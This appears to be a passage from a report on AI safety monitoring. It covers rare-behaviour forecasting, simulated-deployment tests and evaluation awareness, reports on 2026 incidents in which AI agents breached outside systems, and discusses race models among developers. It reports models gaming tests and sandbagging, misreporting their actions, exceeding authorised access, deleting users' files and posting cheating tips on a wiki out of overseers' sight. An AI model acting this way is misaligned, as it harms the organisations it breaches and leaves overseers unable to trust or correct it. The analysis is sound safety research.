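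### Rare behaviours and small tests

If one query in a million leads a model to do something harmful, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. A billion queries after release would produce it about 1,000 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed how testers can learn more from the same queries. A single reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. But if testers have the model answer one query many times, or calculate the probability of a harmful answer directly, they may find that a query that looked safe produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. A few queries carry most of this risk, and the more queries there are, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found this growth regular enough to extrapolate:

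*−log(p) = A × n^(−k)*

Here *n* is the number of queries and *p* is the chance that the riskiest of them produces the behaviour on a single attempt. *A* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming skill with a law of the same form, using computing power in place of the number of queries.

In an invented example, testers measure the values in the first two rows of this table. They would probably see no harmful reply in an ordinary test of either size, but they can estimate the other three values by extending the curve through the first two.

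| Queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, their forecasts for the worst query were too low about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer to release than it is.

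The forecasts also covered misaligned choices. Each of 100,000 prompts gave the model a different assistant role, and the model then answered multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the test has made the model favour the misaligned answer, and in those cases they were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

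Jones and colleagues tested their method on increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. A developer who runs 1,000 queries before release and then serves a billion faces a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it.

### Tests built from real conversations

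In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make test questions resemble real ones by taking them from users. They cut off conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model, and measured real traffic in the same way after its release.

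The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the frequency of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of the 13, about as often as a coin toss would be. The sample is small, but this is a poor result for a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards.

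Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their method would beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The method did not beat that forecast. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no smaller. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

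The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and applying the method to that release in retrospect revealed the problem.

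Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent traffic. OpenAI cautions elsewhere that chats people volunteered may not represent more sensitive uses.

Simulation is much less useful for anticipating rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and that old conversations may not reveal what a model does with new abilities. Their main forecasts also left out coding agents. For those they built a simulator that imitates the responses of software tools, and tested it on the work of OpenAI's own employees. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated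 one 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. The simulator also gave misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 similar to the real ones. This is promising, but the researchers had the original code and records of past tool responses, which they would not have for a new kind of task.

### When a model recognises a test

A larger sample does not correct for evaluation awareness. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it believes are real and 1 per cent of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 1.1 per cent. If it also mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, the rate in actual use will be more than 9 per cent. Running a hundred times as many tests would only make the 1.1 per cent estimate more precise.

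Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They showed another copy of the model complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also counted how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained unprompted statements that the model was in an alignment test, and how often it contained discussion of grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

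| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation from real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

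The first column of percentages measures what the model can work out when asked, and the other two measure what it writes on its own. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The simulated conversations are reassuring on this point because they looked no more like tests than real conversations did.

Evaluation awareness can also grow without anyone training for it. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an experimental stage in the training of OpenAI's o3, in which reinforcement learning improved the model's capabilities before safety training began. The share of tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. OpenAI analysed the same training run again in March 2026 and found that metagaming had increased on both kinds of test, even in some where the model's reasoning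 had not become longer. OpenAI's more recent training runs showed similar increases.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. In one of the tests, testers tell the model that a high score will prevent its deployment and check whether it deliberately does badly. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of attempts, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In another test, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that real conduct is worse than test conduct by some fixed amount.

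### What written reasoning still reveals

Most of these measurements depend on a model writing down the considerations that affect its choice. In one OpenAI test, which pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent at the end of o3's capability training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its other reasons.

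The words in a model's reasoning can also become harder to interpret. During the same training, o3 increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to overseers and graders outside the task, and researchers found these uses only by reading large amounts of its reasoning themselves. While written reasoning is still readable enough, OpenAI is using it to check other ways of detecting metagaming.

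By September 2026 the decline had reached a released model. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and found a substantial drop in how much its written reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Astra can also do much longer tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so overseers may have no reasoning to read for some of its work.

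Williams and colleagues say that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on reasoning that reveals the model's intent. They thought models' reasoning generally still revealed enough, but warned that models might skip important steps, write less legibly or learn to obscure their aims. When they hid the reasoning from the grader in their WildChat study, the average error in forecasting misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing the reasoning may therefore not matter much for the failures they tracked. It probably matters more for a model with a hidden plan, because its answers could look ordinary.

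### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged breaches by their AI systems. The table lists these breaches and two related OpenAI cases by the date they occurred.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's breach | May | By September | September |
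| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | About two months, into June | Weeks before confirming it, according to employees | Early September, through Reuters |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Australian government, 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Attributed to its agents on 20 July | Attack disclosed 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July |
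| An OpenAI agent breached a New South Wales government system | Shortly before 6 October | Within 48 hours | State government, within 48 hours |

The Medicare case has an unusually detailed timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

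The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June (19 June in Australia) and OpenAI's message to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The message went to a public inbox, where staff at the agency that runs Medicare found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 89 days after the breach.

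OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe.

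OpenAI had records of the breach but did not look through them until after the Hugging Face attack, when it began reviewing billions of test and training runs. In October the company said that the review involved about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, with its own models doing much of the reading. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said that OpenAI could warn the New South Wales government within 48 hours because it now monitored models in training in real time. If that result holds up, the company has cut its detection time from weeks to days without getting better at predicting what its models will do.

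Failure to understand the warning signs caused more of the delay in the Hugging Face case. An agent left a first note for other agents on 12 May. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its internal teams saw the message board and some disallowed internet access in late May. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the July incident did not learn how significant this was. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, disclosed it on 16 July and had begun to contain it before OpenAI's staff got in touch. OpenAI (2026) says its security team also noticed the unusual activity. About six weeks passed between the signs in late May and the attack, long enough for a developer to act if the right people had understood them.

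The wiki incident suggests that the public record is incomplete. Nolan reports that volunteers began deleting the agents' pages in June, and that independent researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, many of which gave tips for cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not have covered the full period, because OpenAI limited it to one week of data, according to a *New York Times* report that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited in a letter to the company.

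### Had earlier tests pointed to this conduct?

Earlier testing partly anticipated the Hugging Face attack. METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks, and in July Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. METR's finding showed that Sol sometimes cheated inside a test environment, but not that it would go as far as attacking another company's servers. OpenAI was also running the models with fewer restrictions than its public models have, to measure the most they could do.

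About three weeks before the Medicare breach, OpenAI's internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. This was a sign of the same general problem, but it did not indicate which organisation an agent would enter. The wiki posts were about cheating on tests, a behaviour OpenAI had been measuring for some time.

There were warning signs in Anthropic's case too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which was online by June, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own system cards. Seven involved Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic later named as one of the models behind its three breaches. In its tests of models from several companies, METR had also judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating. It is unclear whether Google had similar warning from any test.

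Testers therefore knew the kind of behaviour before they knew how serious it could become, probably in part because it was rare. OpenAI had notified about 100 organisations after searching billions of runs. Even if each notification covered ten separate episodes, that would be at most one episode per million runs, and a test of 10,000 ordinary runs would have had about a 1 per cent chance of showing one. But the rate must vary widely between tasks, so tests that focus on tasks that encourage cheating could find the behaviour much more often.

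Tests before release also came too late to prevent these incidents. The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic breaches all happened during evaluations, and the wiki agents were working on evaluation tasks. An agent that can reach outside systems can do harm during a test, although testing is usually assumed to be safe and to inform a later decision about release. The developer therefore needs some evidence of how the agent tends to behave before testing it with network access, and has to watch the test as closely as real use.

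### Where testing worked

Tests are better at revealing faults that are common in ordinary work. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

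Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, so someone who followed only its capabilities would have seen an improvement. The improvement and the decline may be related. OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to stop before a task is complete, which it calls laziness, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI's tests had detected the change in propensity, but the company presumably had not predicted it, could not yet explain it, and still planned to investigate the cause.

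This is the clearest case of monitoring working as intended, since OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model and dropped a planned product because of it. The case can't show how accurate the tests were, because nobody will see how often the model would have misbehaved in public use. It also depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on the result. A developer can instead warn of a risk and release the model anyway. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, after OpenAI had warned of potential risks.

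Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Holding back a release protects those users but would not have prevented the breaches at Medicare or Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests.

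## Competing developers: formal models and the record

A company that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, gives its rivals time to overtake it. This matters for monitoring because longer tests and slower releases are the most direct way to gain warning time. Researchers have used mathematical models of a race between developers to study how far competition discourages such caution. Their findings can be compared with what the companies have done since 2024.

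### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the outcome depends only on that team's safety level, *s*. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

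Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, dropping all precautions improves a team's score by half the gap between the least and most capable teams possible.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the table, Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up, and *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Any calculated safety level above 1 counts as 1, which makes the risk zero in the no-information case.

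| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / k | 1 − nµ / ((n+1)k) if µ < k; otherwise k^n / ((n+1)µ^n) |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e (the winner's) | 1 − µ / (e(n+1)) + (µ−e)^(n+1) / (e(n+1)µ^n), if µ is at least e |

Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so Δ/*e* is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.5, and it would prefer a roughly even chance of success to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent.

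When everyone knows everything, the overall risk with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2 is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 per cent. With five teams and the same *e* and µ, it is 1 − 1/3 + 1/192, or 67 per cent. The next table applies the formulas to these and other values.

| Enmity e | µ | Teams | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
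| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

The most capable team wins in every case, so the teams give up safety without changing the result of the race. With five fully informed teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, each team's expected payoff is about 0.07, compared with 0.2 if all of them took full precautions. Reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 in that example lowers the risk from 67 to 45 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to examine one way of reducing enmity, in which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits.

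### Why knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information usually makes the race more dangerous, which they did not expect. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low, but it then wins only if all the other teams are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes large risks whenever any rival is close, which happens much more often. However, when capability counts for little and enmity is moderate, full information is safer than private information (bottom two rows of the table), though complete ignorance is still the safest.

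Every company can see from public benchmarks and METR's time horizons how close its rivals are, which under the formal model is a reason not to publish them. (Anthropic defended its redactions on different grounds, saying it wanted to hide its methods from rivals.) But the model leaves out regulators, customers and learning from other teams' accidents, so it doesn't count the benefits of publishing. Companies can also test each other's released systems themselves, so if outsiders stopped publishing these scores, governments would lose more information than competitors would.

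The risk shown in the formal model is more relevant to unreleased AI systems, which rivals can't test. This is a further reason to show those systems' scores to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them.

### When small leads do not decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They model two states, each with a chance of winning that depends on its lead in score:

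*chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))*

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50.

Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects on safety. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take fewer precautions. When decisiveness (*m*) is low, the first effect is stronger, so the race is safer with public information than with private information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two once *m* exceeds about 6.

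Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, so secrecy had made the race worse. With Sputnik, public information intensified the race instead. The launch revealed that the two countries were close, which pushed the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. They offer one case for each combination of secrecy and gap between competitors, so the history illustrates their model but does not test it.

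Leading in AI development hasn't been very decisive so far. Companies that lose the lead stay in business and often regain it, which suggests that publishing measurements does more good than harm. This would change if AI research became self-sustaining, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. It could change sooner, since companies act on what they believe a lead is worth.

In their basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. A less reassuring result is that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's tests are dangerous too, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. In the version without information, at an enmity of 0.9, safety efforts fall by 45 per cent if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk. A model in which both sides can cause a disaster fits AI better than the basic one, since agents from three different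 companies broke into outside systems in 2026.

A comfortable lead may not make the leader's country safe either. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

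### Knowing how careful rivals are

All these models concern knowledge of capability. Knowledge of precautions may have a different effect, and a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) helps to show why. Two companies choose in each round between safe and unsafe development. As *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains in a follow-up, an unsafe round brings 1.5 steps of progress instead of 1, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins a prize. Every unsafe round also raises the chance that the company loses everything. If *p* is that chance for a company that is unsafe throughout, the average payoffs are:

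| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If *p* is below about 52 per cent, a company choosing between these two strategies does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Above 92 per cent, it does better by being safe. In between, it does better by copying its rival. At 70 per cent, for example, a company with a safe rival earns 59 by being safe and about 36 by being unsafe, while a company with an unsafe rival earns 5.4 by being safe and about 20 by being unsafe. A company in this position has good reason to be safe if it can check that its rival is safe too.

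OpenAI described a similar problem in a 30 November post, saying that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Outside assessors who reported on precautions could therefore reduce the pressure to cut them, even if publishing capabilities increased that pressure. The game can't show by how much, because an unsafe company in it risks only its own payoff, whereas a serious AI accident would also harm people outside the race.

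### One reckless developer among many

More developers can mean more danger even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want only the common good and can each take some step alone. If each acts on their own judgment, the step happens more often than it should, because only one person has to overestimate its value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid.

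If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *p* of releasing a model recklessly, then

*chance of at least one reckless release = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

With *p* at 5 per cent, this probability is 23 per cent for five developers and 40 per cent for ten. If the 5 per cent is a yearly figure, the probability for five developers reaches 54 per cent over three years. Real developers aren't independent, since they read the same research and run similar tests. If they all made the same misjudgments, the yearly figure would stay at 5 per cent however many there were. The true yearly figure for five developers is presumably between 5 and 23 per cent. Good test results from four companies are weak evidence about the fifth.

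Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which each party gives weight to what the others would decide. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting this. Someone who reveals a danger against the wishes of the rest of the industry also acts unilaterally, and monitoring depends on such people. The principle is easier to defend for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

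### How close the real race has been

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. A leading company that delayed a release for a three-month safety review could therefore expect to lose its lead. Models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the best closed ones, so if a company found a dangerous capability and withheld the model, anyone might be able to download something similar about four months later.

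In the race model, fully informed teams this close take few precautions, and some of the record is consistent with this. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test models, down from months. That month OpenAI also added a clause to its safety framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

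Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the unilateral part of that pledge, so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The revised pledge closely resembles the formula Δ/*e*, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. Because the median lead is seven weeks, a company that applies such a rule may seldom be far enough ahead to pause.

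### The pauses of 2026

The companies nevertheless slowed down at times. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

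Anthropic had also held back a model before the Hugging Face incident. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had delayed Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This is consistent with the race model, since a company with an unusually long lead used much of it to be cautious. The pauses after the incidents are harder to reconcile with the model, in which a team knows the risks from the start and has no reason to change course after an accident. Real companies learn from incidents, which can also bring lawsuits or frighten customers.

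In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. His essay links to an open letter with the same aim, *Pacing the Frontier*.

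Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he expected that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, when developers slow down matters as much as how long they slow down for.

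The replies came quickly, with the four biggest laboratories endorsing a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman made the same commitment to embedded evaluators for OpenAI, which also disclosed that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, were more cautious, citing competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord, which asks for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

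### Developments since October

Few binding measures have followed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The accord's signatories met officials on 3 December and set their first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The signatories also aim to put minimum internal standards in place and hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. That deadline is four months after they signed, and METR's time horizon has recently doubled in about the same amount of time.

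The companies asked again for rules on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or release of a model with insufficient safeguards, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each threshold. OpenAI said shared standards were necessary to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, the problem described by the race models.

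Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety work is exempt. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from capability teams to safety and alignment.

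Fourteen days is too short for a thorough outside study. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The wait should set a company back much less than a full pause of the same length, because its researchers can still use the previous model.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Only the company knew the original date, and only it decides when its safety work is finished and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic released new versions of two of its models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

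Not everyone shares this restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large part of such a lead, and a rival that keeps going can take it. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

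### What several developers add to monitoring

The race models suggest that fewer developers would be safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but under their formulas adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. If *e* is 0.5, µ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals.

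The case for having several developers is stronger for monitoring. The formula for reckless releases also applies to discoveries. If each developer independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing and disclosing a fault that all their models share, the chance of disclosure rises from 30 per cent with one developer to 83 per cent with five. Without Anthropic's experiment on models that had learned to cheat, for example, researchers would have had only OpenAI's more reassuring result.

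Having several developers also produces more incidents to learn from while systems are still weak. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, though it is unclear whether the first disclosure prompted the second. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if that attack had happened to it. A sole developer would have had fewer such warnings, and outsiders could not have compared its conduct with another company's.

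Companies may also compete on safety. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often take an interest in it. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is some evidence for his view. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead by example, and so draws others into both races. He considers this a poor tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

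A single developer would also have enormous power if its system worked. OpenAI gives a related reason for wanting many successful companies instead of one winner, although it benefits from a rule that lets it stay in the market. The race models leave out how the winner would use its power and treat a single team's success as a good outcome regardless.

### The case against slowing down

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Huamani and Chan report that the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also opposes a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models because of safety and security concerns. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, since they show that companies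 can act alone. But each company decided for itself how long to wait, and OpenAI says its pause was costly.

The race model gives some support to the worry about China. If *e* is 1 and a rule that binds only the leader shrinks its advantage from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader's equilibrium safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so a one-sided slowdown could make the race more dangerous. A rule that also set minimum precautions would prevent this for the companies it covered, but an American law would not cover Chinese companies.

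Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if development stopped completely, and less if researchers kept working with older models. The loss would recur with each generation. He thinks the United States can accept this delay, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead. He still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. thezvi asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included all those states, since his other objections, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, would still apply.

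Other critics distrust the people who would write and enforce the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and small developers cannot. The objection is weaker if the rules cover only the handful of companies able to train a frontier model, but such rules would leave out the downloadable models a few months behind. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan covers aligning AI at length but never addresses aligning the officials who could block it. A regulator with that power could misuse it or make mistakes, and if only the regulator received the confidential data, outsiders would find its decisions as hard to check as the companies' decisions are now.
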